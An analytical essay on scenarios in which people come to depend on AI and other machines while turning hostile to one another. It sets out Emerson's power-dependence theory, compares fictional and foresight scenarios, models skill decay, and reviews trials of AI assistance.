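# Building and testing long-run scenarios of machine dependence and social rivalry

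## What the scenarios claim and the terms they use

Scenarios of machine dependence and social rivalry describe a future, usually set around the middle of the century, in which people cannot easily do without machines and treat one another as rivals or enemies. Parts of this future appear in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe people who hand one small task after another to AI systems, lose the skill and confidence to act alone, and gradually withdraw from other people. Grey and Segerie compare them with the humans in the film *Wall-E*.

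The bare claim combines three assertions: people depend heavily on machines, people are hostile to one another, and the dependence causes the hostility. A reader who accepts the first, which is the easiest to believe, may accept the other two without noticing. It helps to consider all four combinations of high or low dependence and high or low hostility.

| | Low hostility | High hostility |
|---|---|---|
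| **Low dependence** | A software outage is a nuisance; clerks go back to paper and neighbours help out. | Staff can do the work by hand, but the town has split into camps that will not hire or trade with each other. |
| **High dependence** | Hospitals stall when the software stops, and people share what they have until it comes back. | Hospitals stall, and people hoard, blame and threaten one another. |

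Only the bottom right-hand cell matches the scenario, and even a society that clearly belongs in that cell would not show that dependence caused the hostility. The hostility may have come first, since people who already distrust one another may prefer a machine to a human clerk or referee. A wave of job losses could also increase both dependence and hostility. The causal claim is that these same people would be less hostile if they had kept more ways of managing without machines.

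### Dependence

The dependence half of the claim came true long ago in the everyday sense of the word, since hardly anyone in a rich country could get through a month without electric pumps. The sociologist Emerson (1962) gives a more useful definition in *Power-Dependence Relations*, which is about people and groups who need things from each other. In his account, A depends more on B the more A cares about what B supplies, and less the easier it is for A to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the difficulty of switching. For example, an employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer, provided that taking one of those offers involves little extra travel or similar trouble.

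Emerson used the language of proportion ("directly", "inversely"), but he specified only the direction of each relationship and left the exact function to experiment. Anyone who writes dependence as value divided by alternatives therefore claims more than he did. His actors are always persons or groups, so applying the idea to machines is an extension, though it seems a safe one if the definition is limited to losses. Machine dependence is therefore the loss that a person, organisation or society would suffer on losing a machine, given the alternatives left.

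An invented clinic makes this concrete. With a machine that reads scans, the clinic gets through 100 scans a day. One morning the machine is gone, and the staff manage 60. Three months later, after some retraining and hiring, they manage 90. If $Q_m$ is daily output with the machine and $Q(t)$ is output at time $t$ after losing it, dependence is

$$D(t) = \frac{Q_m - Q(t)}{Q_m},$$

which gives (100 − 60)/100 = 40% on the first day and (100 − 90)/100 = 10% after three months. Both figures are correct, and a claim about "dependence" that leaves out the time allowed for adjustment could mean either. The path between them matters as well. If the shortfall shrinks evenly from 40 scans a day to 10 over 60 working days, the clinic misses about 1,500 scans along the way.

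Dependence on this measure also differs from use. A clinic that runs every scan through the machine but could read all 100 without it has a dependence of zero. A high figure need not mean that anyone has lost a skill. Suppose the clinic read 70 scans a day before it bought the machine. Of the 40 scans it loses on the first day, 30 are the gain that the machine brought, and the other 10 reflect staff or skills that have gone since. Only those 10 are a loss of fallback, meaning a person, skill or system that can do the work if the machine fails.

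Output alone can understate the clinic's dependence, though. If the clinic gets back to 90 scans only by paying for two extra radiologists or by missing more tumours, 10% is too low, because Emerson's rule about the cost of alternatives applies here too. He also held that no single measure is the right one for a concept this general, so the clinic's percentage is one reasonable choice among several.

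Emerson was mainly interested in power, which he related to dependence with the equation $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$, meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. The company that supplies a clinic's scan reader can raise the price or change the terms, which the machine itself cannot do. The clinic's dependence on the supplier may be very different from its dependence on the machine. If five companies sell equivalent scan readers and switching is cheap, the clinic could lose 40% of its output without any scan reader and still depend very little on any one seller.

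Where power is lopsided, Emerson listed four changes that even it out, and each has a counterpart at the clinic:

- The clinic can come to care less about reading so many scans.
- It can build alternatives, such as trained readers or a second supplier.
- The supplier can come to value the clinic more, perhaps as a prestigious customer.
- Clinics can band together, so that the supplier has nobody else to sell to.

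He distinguished all of these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side adjusts its values until the stronger side's demands stop hurting, but the imbalance remains. Asking people whether they feel dependent can therefore miss actual dependence, since people who have accepted a supplier's terms may answer no and still be unable to leave.

### Rivalry, hostility, violence and withdrawal

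The phrase "rivals or enemies" covers at least two conditions, and loose versions of the scenario add two more.

Rivalry is competition between people or groups for something that one side gains at the other's expense. Two firms that bid for the same contract are rivals, though their managers may be good friends. Hostility is dislike, distrust or willingness to harm. It can exist without rivalry, as when a man loathes a neighbour he doesn't compete with. Violence is deliberate physical harm by one person or group to another, and most hostile people never commit it. Withdrawal means having less to do with other people. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot has withdrawn, but may still think well of other people.

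Each of these four needs different evidence. More applicants for each flat would be a sign of rivalry, and fewer shared meals would be a sign of withdrawal, but neither is enough to show that people are turning into enemies.

Emerson's theory shows how easy it is to skip the step from lower dependence to hostility. He defined the cohesion of a relationship as the average of the two sides' dependence on each other. If people start to get from machines what they used to get from friends, colleagues and neighbours, they will depend less on one another, and cohesion will fall by definition. That is a real and possibly important consequence of machine dependence, but it isn't the same as hostility, since two strangers in different cities hardly depend on each other and have no quarrel.

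The textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie describes both dependence on AI and social distrust but connects them only loosely. In the passage on enfeeblement, their word for the erosion of human abilities through overdependence on AI, people withdraw from human relationships, and the social bonds they would need in a crisis grow weaker. Distrust appears in a different passage, on the danger of values becoming fixed, where persuasive AI systems leave people unsure whom to believe, and people retreat into ideological enclaves and find it harder to cooperate. The chapter therefore attributes distrust mainly to persuasion and disinformation, while it links lost skills mainly to isolation. Anyone who wants to argue that dependence itself makes people hostile has to explain how.

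### Scenario, forecast and plausibility

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found considerable agreement about what a scenario is, despite long-standing complaints from scholars of foresight that there is none. They collected 405 passages containing the words "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that amounted to definitions, and counted the terms in them. In their composite definition, a scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's control, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Their library came mostly from one school, intuitive logics, whose members value plausibility over probability, so there may be less agreement across the field as a whole.

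For judging claims about 2050, a scenario can be defined simply as a coherent account of how a possible future comes about, with no probability attached. A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a given date. In one scenario, hospitals come to rely on one supplier, and an outage in 2041 sets two regions against each other. "There is a 5% chance that this happens by the end of 2050" would be a forecast if "this" were precisely defined.

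A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Each year the US central bank tests large banks against a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 version, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applies to 32 banks, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The Federal Reserve stresses in its announcement that the scenarios "are not forecasts". In the scenario document, the Federal Reserve (2026) explains that it uses the results, in part, to set how much capital large banks must hold (though it has frozen the current requirements until 2027 while it takes comments on its models). The recession needs to be specific enough for someone to calculate the losses. A health ministry could study machine dependence in the same way, by asking how many patients its hospitals could treat in a week without their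 software. The answer would be useful even if such a week had only a one in a hundred chance of happening.

"Plausible" is an awkward term that falls between possible and probable. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible when enough evidence supports it for people to consider it "occurrable". In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the emissions scenarios that the next round of climate models will run, and define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood. They concede that this judgement is subjective and changes over time. They no longer consider SSP5-8.5, the very high emissions path from the previous round, plausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, climate policy has emerged and recent emissions have followed a lower course.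 They decline to assign probabilities to the new scenarios. They keep one with emissions "as high as plausible" for exploring risk, though they expect people to judge it less likely than the middle of the range.

In that usage, a plausible scenario has a likelihood above some low threshold, but the word "plausible" doesn't indicate how far above. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) questions whether the field should separate the two ideas so sharply, though its proposals are tentative.

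Ordinary readers may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths and British house prices, together with a current value for each. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a later date, which their instructions said should be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on their group. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was roughly £66,000 to £85,000 under "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 under "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 under "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for COVID-19 deaths. The participants were graduates from an online panel, so professional planners might distinguish the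 terms better. But most people who read a scenario about 2050 are not professional planners, and an author who calls it plausible should expect many of them to think it will probably happen.

### Making the claim checkable

The claim "By mid-century people cannot easily do without machines, and they treat one another as enemies" fits almost any outcome, because some people in 2050 will be helpless without a machine and some will hate their neighbours. A testable version has to specify who it covers, where, by what date, compared with what, and by which measure.

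"Humanity" is too broad for any survey or drill to cover. A workable alternative is the countries that were members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, in 2026, with a rule that more than half of them must qualify. A country qualifies only if every part of the claim holds there. If 60% of countries were highly dependent and 60% were highly hostile, as few as 20% could be both.

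In these scenarios, "machines" means AI systems, which are software that does work a trained person would otherwise do, whether on a screen or in a robot. The term excludes machines such as pumps and lorries because people already depend on them, which would make the claim trivial.

Each claim in the scenarios needs its own comparison. For dependence, the comparison is between a service with its AI systems and the same service without them. To measure a change in hostility, researchers need an earlier survey with the same wording, and nobody in 2050 can go back and ask questions that researchers failed to ask in the 2020s. For the causal link, the comparison is with the same countries if their dependence had not grown. No one can observe that, so researchers would have to estimate it from places where dependence grew at different speeds.

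Dependence will have to be measured through drills at a sample of sites, real outages, and estimates based on the number and skill of the remaining staff, because nobody will switch off a country's hospitals for three months as a test. A threshold of a 40% loss of service on the first day and a 25% loss after three months would identify services that stay crippled. The invented clinic, which loses 40% and then 10%, would not count. Distrust alone is a weak sign of hostility, since careful people distrust strangers without wishing them ill, so it makes sense to require strong dislike as well. Rivalry, violence and withdrawal should be measured separately, and a rise in any of them should not count as confirming the claim about hostility.

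The thresholds are choices, and other people could defend different ones. What matters is that the author fixes them before seeing the results. It is also worth judging the parts separately as well as together, because the whole can never be more probable than its least probable part, and a judge in 2050 might confirm the dependence and the hostility and still be unable to settle the cause. With those choices made, the claim becomes:

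> By 31 December 2050, more than half of the countries that belonged to the OECD in 2026 each meet three conditions. The first is **dependence**. In at least two of three services (hospital care, payments and food distribution), losing AI systems would cut output by at least 40% on the first day and leave it at least 25% lower after three months, both compared with output when those systems are running. These losses are measured in drills or real outages at a representative sample of sites, with independent estimates where no site has gone three months without the systems. The second is **hostility**. The share of adults who both say that most people cannot be trusted and rate at least one other large social group in their country at 20 or lower, on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), is at least 15 percentage points higher than in a baseline national survey that asked the same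 questions in 2028 or earlier. The third is a **causal link** between the two. At least a third of that rise would not have happened if dependence had stayed at its level in the year of the baseline survey, according to comparisons between otherwise similar places where dependence grew at different speeds.

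## Choosing a starting point among existing scenarios

A scenario built around this claim can start from existing work. For more than 150 years, novelists, essayists and foresight organisations have described people who cannot manage without machines. Many have also described people who are hostile to one another, though often in a different work. Four questions help to sort this material: who depends on what, who is hostile to whom, what connects the dependence to the hostility, and by what date this happens.

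The connection between dependence and hostility is usually the hardest part of a scenario to identify. A rough check is to remove the dependence from the story and ask whether the hostility would remain. If it would, the scenario only describes two problems that happen at the same time.

### Dependence without enemies

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) depicts almost total dependence. People live alone in small underground rooms, where a single global Machine supplies their air, food, medicine and conversation. The air on the surface is toxic, so they have nowhere else to go, and they have forgotten how to repair the Machine. When the Mending Apparatus, the part that fixes the other parts, begins to fail, nobody can take over its work. Forster's people lose everything permanently, whereas the invented clinic lost 40% of its output and recovered most of it within three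 months.

They are hardly enemies, though. Vashti, one of the two main characters, likes talking to her friends through the Machine and dislikes meeting anyone in person, including her son Kuno. The story does contain persecution, since people who refuse to worship the Machine risk expulsion to the surface and probable death. But Forster mostly describes withdrawal from others, and his ending conflicts with the hostile version of the scenario, because Kuno comes to Vashti's ruined room as the Machine collapses and they embrace for the first time since he was a child.

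Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) comes a little closer to hostility. On the planet Solaria, a small human population lives on scattered estates, with thousands of robots for each person. People see one another by hologram, and after several centuries they find it disgusting to share a room with anyone. Their disgust is stronger than Vashti's impatience, but a Solarian may still chat happily by hologram with someone whose physical presence would be unbearable. With so much land and so many servants, Solarians also have little to compete for. If anything, the novel suggests an argument against the scenario, because people who need nothing from one another may have less to fight about.

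The best-known statement of extreme dependence comes from Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in his article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). In one of the two futures the passage describes, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching it off would amount to suicide. This future does not depend on anyone hating anyone else. It is an early sketch of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and consent.

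In Kaczynski's other future, people keep control of the machines, but only a small elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs anyone else's labour, so it might kill off the masses, let them die out, or look after them like pets. The ill will between people therefore belongs to this future, where some people can still switch the machines off. Merging the two futures would produce a frightening scenario that Kaczynski didn't describe.

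Heavy dependence can even go with general goodwill. The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) contains six stories about the next thousand years, which an international network of futures researchers developed from a panel study in 1999 and 2000. In "Still Alive at 3000", people depend utterly on technologies that manipulate matter inside the atom. They have also abolished poverty and agreed on a global code of ethics, though they went through cyber and biological wars to get there. In "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix", violence leads to dependence, the reverse of the usual scenario. War, disease and earthquakes wreck much of civilisation, and the survivors then create artificial life forms to run their energy, food and water.

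### Hostility without much dependence

Climate researchers use five storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, to describe how societies might develop over this century. The third, SSP3, is titled "Regional rivalry". In it, nationalism revives, governments put their own security and supplies first, and countries invest little in education and technology. SSP3 includes hostility, at least between states, but its slow technical progress makes it a poor setting for a story about dependence on AI.

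*Global Trends 2040* (2021), a report by the US National Intelligence Council, has a similar gap. In "Separate Silos", one of its five scenarios, the world breaks up into economic and security blocs with their own supply chains and walled-off parts of the internet. Governments put up these barriers to protect themselves from outside threats. The dependence they worry about is mainly on other countries, so they try to become self-sufficient.

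*Green China dominates* is the first of four context scenarios for Europe in 2050 from Eionet, a network of environmental bodies that works with the European Environment Agency. In the second, "Withdrawal society", repeated crises in climate, health, finance and geopolitics exhaust people. Populist governments use rising unemployment to promote hostility to migration, closed borders lead to violent clashes, and the rich retreat into guarded settlements. Machines matter mainly at the end of this sequence, when many people, rich and poor, escape into virtual worlds. A researcher who surveyed that society in 2050 might find heavy use of machines alongside a lot of hostility, but would get the direction of causation wrong by concluding that the machines had caused the hostility.

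Two of the other Eionet scenarios describe very different outcomes of advanced technology. In "Strong together", automation gives people more leisure, and countries cooperate after a series of shared crises. In "Green China dominates", an authoritarian state uses AI for social control, and Chinese military power generally keeps international tensions from becoming open conflicts, but resentment persists.

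### Fighting over the machines themselves

Samuel Butler, an English author who spent several years in New Zealand, was writing about machine dependence by 1863. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces how his view became more pessimistic. In a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that year, Butler suggested that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people well because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. In Emerson's terms, this mutual dependence would hold the relationship together.

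By the time he wrote the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler was more worried. According to Taylor and Dorin, he now described machines as parasites on people's preference for material comfort, because this preference leads people to spend more and more labour on improving machines. He also feared that machines would make differences in physical strength unimportant, so natural selection would stop maintaining the human body and it would degenerate.

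*Erewhon* also involves conflict between people. Before the narrator arrives, "machinists" and "anti-machinists" have fought a civil war, and the winners have got rid of most of the machinery. The story partly passes the check of removing the dependence, because without machines there would have been nothing to fight about. But the war starts over what machines will become, and people can argue about that long before they are helpless without machines.

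"The Great Divides", another of the thousand-year stories from The Millennium Project, has a milder version of this quarrel. Humanity splits into "standard humans", who reject much advanced technology, and "con-techs", who merge with it. Some people fear losing the knowledge to fix technologies they have come to depend on totally, while others expect a global computer mind to become a dictator. A religious backlash follows, and the two sides coexist uneasily for several hundred years. Artificial life forms may help to keep the peace between them.

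"The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire", from the same collection, is mostly about hostility between people and robots. In 2235 most of the world's robots join a common network and share what they know. They come to outdo people at almost everything, and people become a tolerated and rather pitied caste. From about 2500, human commandos study the robots' weaknesses and, over three generations, carry out a plan to stop them from reproducing. The plan works, and people slowly escape their dependence without the suicide that Kaczynski predicted. But we can learn little from a war against robots about whether people will turn on each other, since a common enemy could just as well unite them.

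John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935) is closer to the bare claim. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, a machine meets all the basic needs of a human-like race on a distant planet, and the race loses its intelligence, its civility and its ability to look after itself. The machine then decides to leave so that they can learn to live without it. Loss of civility is a plausible early form of hostility, but the summary lists it with the other losses without explaining how it happens. A scenario builder would want to know why people who no longer have to work for food would become ruder to one another.

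### Fighting over who gains from the machines

In Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), a fast-food restaurant installs software that tells its staff, through headsets, what to do next. Later versions take over most service work, and unemployed Americans end up in cramped government housing with little hope of leaving. Contraceptives in their water keep them from having children, because the wealthy few who run the country want them to die out. The hostility is mainly that of the wealthy toward the unemployed.

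Brain also includes a comparison. His narrator escapes to the Australia Project, a society that has similar technology but gives everyone a share of what the machines produce. He gets in because his father once bought shares. People there rely on machines at least as much, since most accept AI implants, and they live well together. The two societies differ in who owns the machines, so *Manna* is a story about ownership, in which dependence makes things worse for people who own nothing.

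The most useful foresight study for a 2050 scenario makes a similar comparison with three futures. The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) gives each of them a world workforce of 6 billion and the arrival in the 2030s of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. They differ in what happens to workers:

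| Billions of workers in 2050 | It's Complicated | Political/Economic Turmoil | If Humans Were Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In the informal economy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unemployed or in transition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

"Political/Economic Turmoil" has more hostility between people than any other scenario discussed here. Working taxpayers resent the unemployed, people with technological enhancements look down on poorer "naturals", and cheating and physical violence are common in everyday life. Autonomous weapons massacre thousands of unemployed demonstrators in six cities, and mobs burn robot factories. The Millennium Project attributes the strife mainly to job losses, the lack of a guaranteed income and governments' failure to plan.

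The order of events also matters. Factional politics has already ended serious debate about the economy by the 2020s, and the great wave of job losses begins only late in that decade. Hostility helps to cause the joblessness by keeping governments from preparing for it, and the joblessness then makes people more hostile. Two billion people without work or a guaranteed income would probably be angry even if society depended so little on machines that every hospital could go back to paper the next morning. In "If Humans Were Free", by contrast, most people are content even though artificial general intelligence runs the basic infrastructure of cities, which must make them highly dependent on it. A basic income and a lower cost of living explain much of the difference.

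"Turmoil" does briefly describe one link that arises from dependence itself. When networked devices fail, nobody can tell whether the cause is a software bug or sabotage, or who might be behind it, and people grow more paranoid. Attacks on automated transport and health care then help anti-technology politicians take power in some major countries. This link would be weaker if people had a fallback, because they would have less reason to look for a culprit when a failure did little harm. Free virtual reality, which its critics call "cyber heroin", has the opposite effect because it keeps people occupied and away from revolutionary movements.

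Eionet's "Digital divisions" also features both machines and hostility, but dependence on machines doesn't cause the hostility. By 2050, people in many regions manage daily life largely online, while cults and conspiracy stories spread through digital networks and produce a permanent "cultural war". Those stories would spread just as well if everyone could live comfortably offline. Many people also grow closer to their physical neighbours because they work from home.

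Dependence is more central to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a Brussels think tank, each with two endings. One scenario, "Big AI", begins with a few American companies supplying AI agents to much of the world. In the ending called "Silicon blackmail", office workers use these companies' tools because they have no workable alternative. The companies hint that they may leave the European Union unless it weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, American firms begin to suspend their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running while relations with Washington collapse.

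The other ending, "The agent economy", removes that dependence. A European company produces a competitive system, and users can often switch to it or to community-built alternatives. One large American firm carries out its threat to leave, and Europe manages without it. The two endings also differ in other ways, such as the reach of American restrictions on open models, but the Centre for Future Generations has come close to applying Emerson's rule. Europe stands firm in both, but losing American suppliers hurts it badly when it has no alternatives and much less when it does. The main weakness of "Silicon blackmail" as a starting point is that the conflict is between governments and companies. Protests break out, but nothing in the story turns ordinary people against each other.

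In "Hot war", an ending to the think tank's "Arms race" scenario, rivalry comes before dependence. The United States and China automate their military command because each fears falling behind. When China invades Taiwan in 2028, the automated systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, leaving people little time to stop them. Dependence makes an existing conflict more dangerous in this scenario, and may affect the scale of violence more than how much people dislike each other.

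### How often the link is missing

The table sets the answers side by side. It leaves out the peaceful scenarios, which serve mainly as comparisons.

| Scenario | Who depends on what | Who is hostile to whom | What connects them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* | People, on machines that make life comfortable | Machinists and anti-machinists | Fear of what machines will become | None |
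| Forster, "The Machine Stops" | Everyone, on one Machine for everything | Hardly anyone; people avoid each other | No general hostility to explain | None |
| Campbell, "The Machine" | A human-like race, on a machine that meets its basic needs | Not specified; civility declines | Assumed | None |
| Asimov, *The Naked Sun* | Solarians, on robots | Nobody in general; people find company disgusting | No general hostility to explain | Distant future |
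| Kaczynski, as quoted by Joy | Humankind, on decisions by machines | An elite and the masses, in a separate future | None | None |
| Brain, *Manna* | Employers, on software; the jobless, on state housing | Rich owners towards the jobless | Ownership | 2010 to 2050 at first; Brain's site later dropped the years |
| The Millennium Project, "Political/Economic Turmoil" | Cities and services, on networked devices | Taxpayers and jobless, enhanced people and "naturals", many others | Job losses and failed politics; in part, unexplained breakdowns | 2050 |
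| The Millennium Project, "The Great Divides" | Con-techs, on the technology they merge with | Con-techs and standard humans, mildly | Partly fear of dependence | By 3000 |
| The Millennium Project, "Robot Empire" | People, on networked robots | People towards robots | Resentment of an inferior role | 2235 to after 2500 |
| Eionet, "Withdrawal society" | Little; some people escape into virtual worlds | Nationalists towards migrants | Crises come first | 2050 |
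| Eionet, "Digital divisions" | Much of daily life, on digital networks | Cultural camps | Cults and conspiracy stories online | 2050 |
| National Intelligence Council, "Separate Silos" | Mainly countries, on one another | Rival blocs | Fear of outside threats | 2040 |
| Climate researchers, SSP3 | Little that is new | Rival countries | Nationalism | To 2100 |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Silicon blackmail" | Europe, on a few American suppliers | European and American governments, firms and regulators | Suppliers use their leverage | 2028 |
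| Centre for Future Generations, "Hot war" | Armed forces, on automated command | The United States and China | Rivalry leads to automation, which speeds up war | 2028 |

Eight of these 15 scenarios contain both dependence on machines and hostility between people. "The Machine Stops", *The Naked Sun* and "Robot Empire" have the dependence but little hostility, while "Withdrawal society", "Separate Silos" and SSP3 have the hostility but little dependence. Kaczynski's passage has both, but in separate futures.

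Of the eight scenarios, only "Silicon blackmail" traces step by step how dependence leads to conflict. In the other seven, the reader has to assume all or part of that link. *Erewhon* and "The Great Divides" come closest, because fear of dependence helps to divide people. In *Manna* and most of "Turmoil" the trouble comes from ownership and lost work, and in "Hot war" the rivalry already exists. The count depends on some judgement calls (a stricter reader might leave out Campbell's story, since rudeness is a weak form of hostility), but reclassifying one or two scenarios wouldn't change the overall pattern much.

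### What fiction can contribute

Fiction is good at isolating a mechanism, which researchers can study even if they don't believe the plot. Asimov gives people every material comfort and takes away their need for one another, which no government could do as an experiment. His scenario suggests studying whether people who seldom meet in person come to find meetings unpleasant, and whether that unpleasantness ever turns into ill will. *Manna* suggests comparing places that adopt the same machines under different ownership. Forster's story suggests asking who still knows how to repair the system that repairs everything else.

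None of this makes the stories evidence. Forster chose to have his characters avoid each other, and he could have chosen otherwise. He wrote "The Machine Stops" partly as a rebuttal to H. G. Wells, whose *A Modern Utopia* (1905) was more optimistic about the future, so he had a reason to make the outcome bad. Agreement among the stories adds little support, because stories that share an influence are closer to repetitions of one idea than to independent sources. Taylor and Dorin report that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and they find echoes of Butler in several later writers, including Campbell.

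Successful predictions about gadgets can also mislead. Forster described something like video calls in a 1909 story, which the BBC's Will Gompertz praised during the 2020 lockdowns as a startlingly accurate picture of life. But people were isolated in 2020 because of a virus, and they used screens to cope. Forster's success in predicting the device is therefore very weak evidence that he was right about it making people avoid one another.

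Foresight studies deserve only a little more trust on this point. The Millennium Project's thousand-year study did ask a panel to rate 19 factors, such as nanotechnology and human genetics, for plausibility, importance and how far policy could change them. But the panel rated each factor separately, so a high score for nanotechnology doesn't show whether nanotechnology would make people hostile. Even if the panel had rated such links, its opinions about the year 3000 would be weak evidence.

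### A workable base for 2050

"Political/Economic Turmoil" is the best starting point among these scenarios because it is set in the right year and its hostility is between ordinary people. It needs heavy cutting, though, since it includes a biological attack that kills more than 125 million people in 2035, robot massacres, climate-driven migration and machine intelligence beyond human control. Any one of these could make people frightened and hostile, so nobody could tell what dependence on machines had added. The dates also need work, because world unemployment in the scenario passes 15–20% in the early 2020s, when the real rate stayed in single figures.

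The dependence should come from "Silicon blackmail", which describes it better and lets the builder identify the supplier, what the users would lose and which alternatives have disappeared. "The agent economy" can serve as the comparison in which alternatives survive. The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations start in mid-2025 and none runs past 2032, so they leave at least 18 years to fill. But their early stages already overlap with real events, which lets a builder correct them before extending them.

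Joining the two stories leaves a gap that neither fills. In "Silicon blackmail" Europeans have good reason to be angry with the companies and with Washington, but no particular reason to be angry with one another. Suppose a supplier cuts its capacity and can serve only half of a country's hospitals. Patients in one region then gain at the expense of patients in another, and the regions become rivals. They might still agree on a fair way to share the remaining capacity, so the builder has to explain why they would come to hate each other instead.

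## Working out how dependence on machines grows

In "Silicon blackmail", Europeans already have no workable alternative to American AI tools when the suppliers make their threats. A scenario that runs to 2050 has to explain how people become that dependent, and the explanation differs for a single worker, an organisation and a whole society.

Dependence can grow even if staff keep all their skills. Suppose a better machine raises the invented clinic's output from 100 scans a day to 140, while the staff can still read 70 a day unaided, as they did before they had a machine. Losing the machine would now cut the clinic's output by 50% instead of 30%. Unless the clinic could hire more readers within three months, its loss would stay well above the 25% that the claim about 2050 requires. Deskilling, the loss of ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it, would increase the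 loss further by reducing the number of scans the staff could read without the machine.

### How one person's skill fades

A radiologist lets a machine read scans because it is faster. She gets less practice, so her unaided readings become slower and less reliable, which gives her more reason to use the machine.

An invented model shows how much the amount of practice could matter. Assume that an unpractised skill decays by 5% a year and that practice slows the decay in proportion. If someone still does a share $h$ of the tasks by hand, the fraction of the skill left after $t$ years is

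$$S(t) = \left[1 - 0.05\,(1 - h)\right]^{t}.$$

A radiologist who reads 20% of her scans unaided loses 4% of her remaining skill each year. From 2026 to 2050, she keeps $0.96^{24}$, or about 38%, of her skill. A colleague who reads 80% unaided loses 1% a year and keeps about 79%.

That calculation holds $h$ fixed, so it leaves out the temptation to delegate more as the skill fades. Suppose the colleague starts by reading 80% of scans by hand, but lowers that share in proportion to her decline in skill. By 2050 she has 69% of her original skill, reads 55% of scans by hand, and loses skill more than twice as fast as at the start.

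If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, 60% of the people working in 2026 will have retired by 2050. The table gives the average skill of the workforce in 2050 as a percentage of a 2026 worker's skill, assuming recruits forget at the same rate as everyone else.

| | 20% of tasks by hand | 80% of tasks by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody retires | 38% | 79% |
| Recruits start with full skill | 53% | 85% |
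| Recruits start with half the skill | 34% | 58% |

Retirement keeps average skill higher if new recruits get the old training, because they have had less time to forget it. In the 20% column, retirement lowers the average only when recruits start with less than about 59% of the old starting skill. If recruits never learn to work unaided, the average falls to 15%. Anyone building a scenario with a steep loss of skill by 2050 therefore has to specify how beginners are trained, as well as how much veterans forget.

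The 5% is made up, and the result is sensitive to it. At 2% a year, the radiologist who reads only 20% by hand would still have 68% of her skill in 2050. The smooth curve is another assumption. Real skills may drop quickly and then level off, and someone who once had a skill can often relearn it faster than a beginner could learn it.

An obvious objection is that people have always handed skills to tools and been better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sailors who lost the ability to navigate by the stars and gained GPS. The paper counts this as deskilling but not as disempowerment, because a person without that skill can still see the world accurately, judge it by their own values and act accordingly. This seems right about the sailors, but they still depend on GPS, and their lost skill would matter a good deal if the signal failed.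 How much a lost skill matters depends mainly on what else could do the job.

### Short trials with an AI assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials in which 1,222 people in the United States worked through a series of problems online. One group had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar. It was already loaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The control group did the same problems without the assistant. For the last three problems, the assistant disappeared without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

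| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Effect on solving (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the groups in units of the typical spread between people, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. In the second trial they used an unaided pretest instead, and the effect fell by more than half.

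How people used the assistant seems to have affected their results. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the 12% who reported not using it at all solved 89%, far more than the control group. This suggests that these groups differed in ways the pretest did not pick up.

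These results mostly reflect missed practice. The control group had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong, while many in the AI group had copied answers. The trials are therefore more relevant to the recruit who never learns a skill, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling", than to the radiologist who forgets one.

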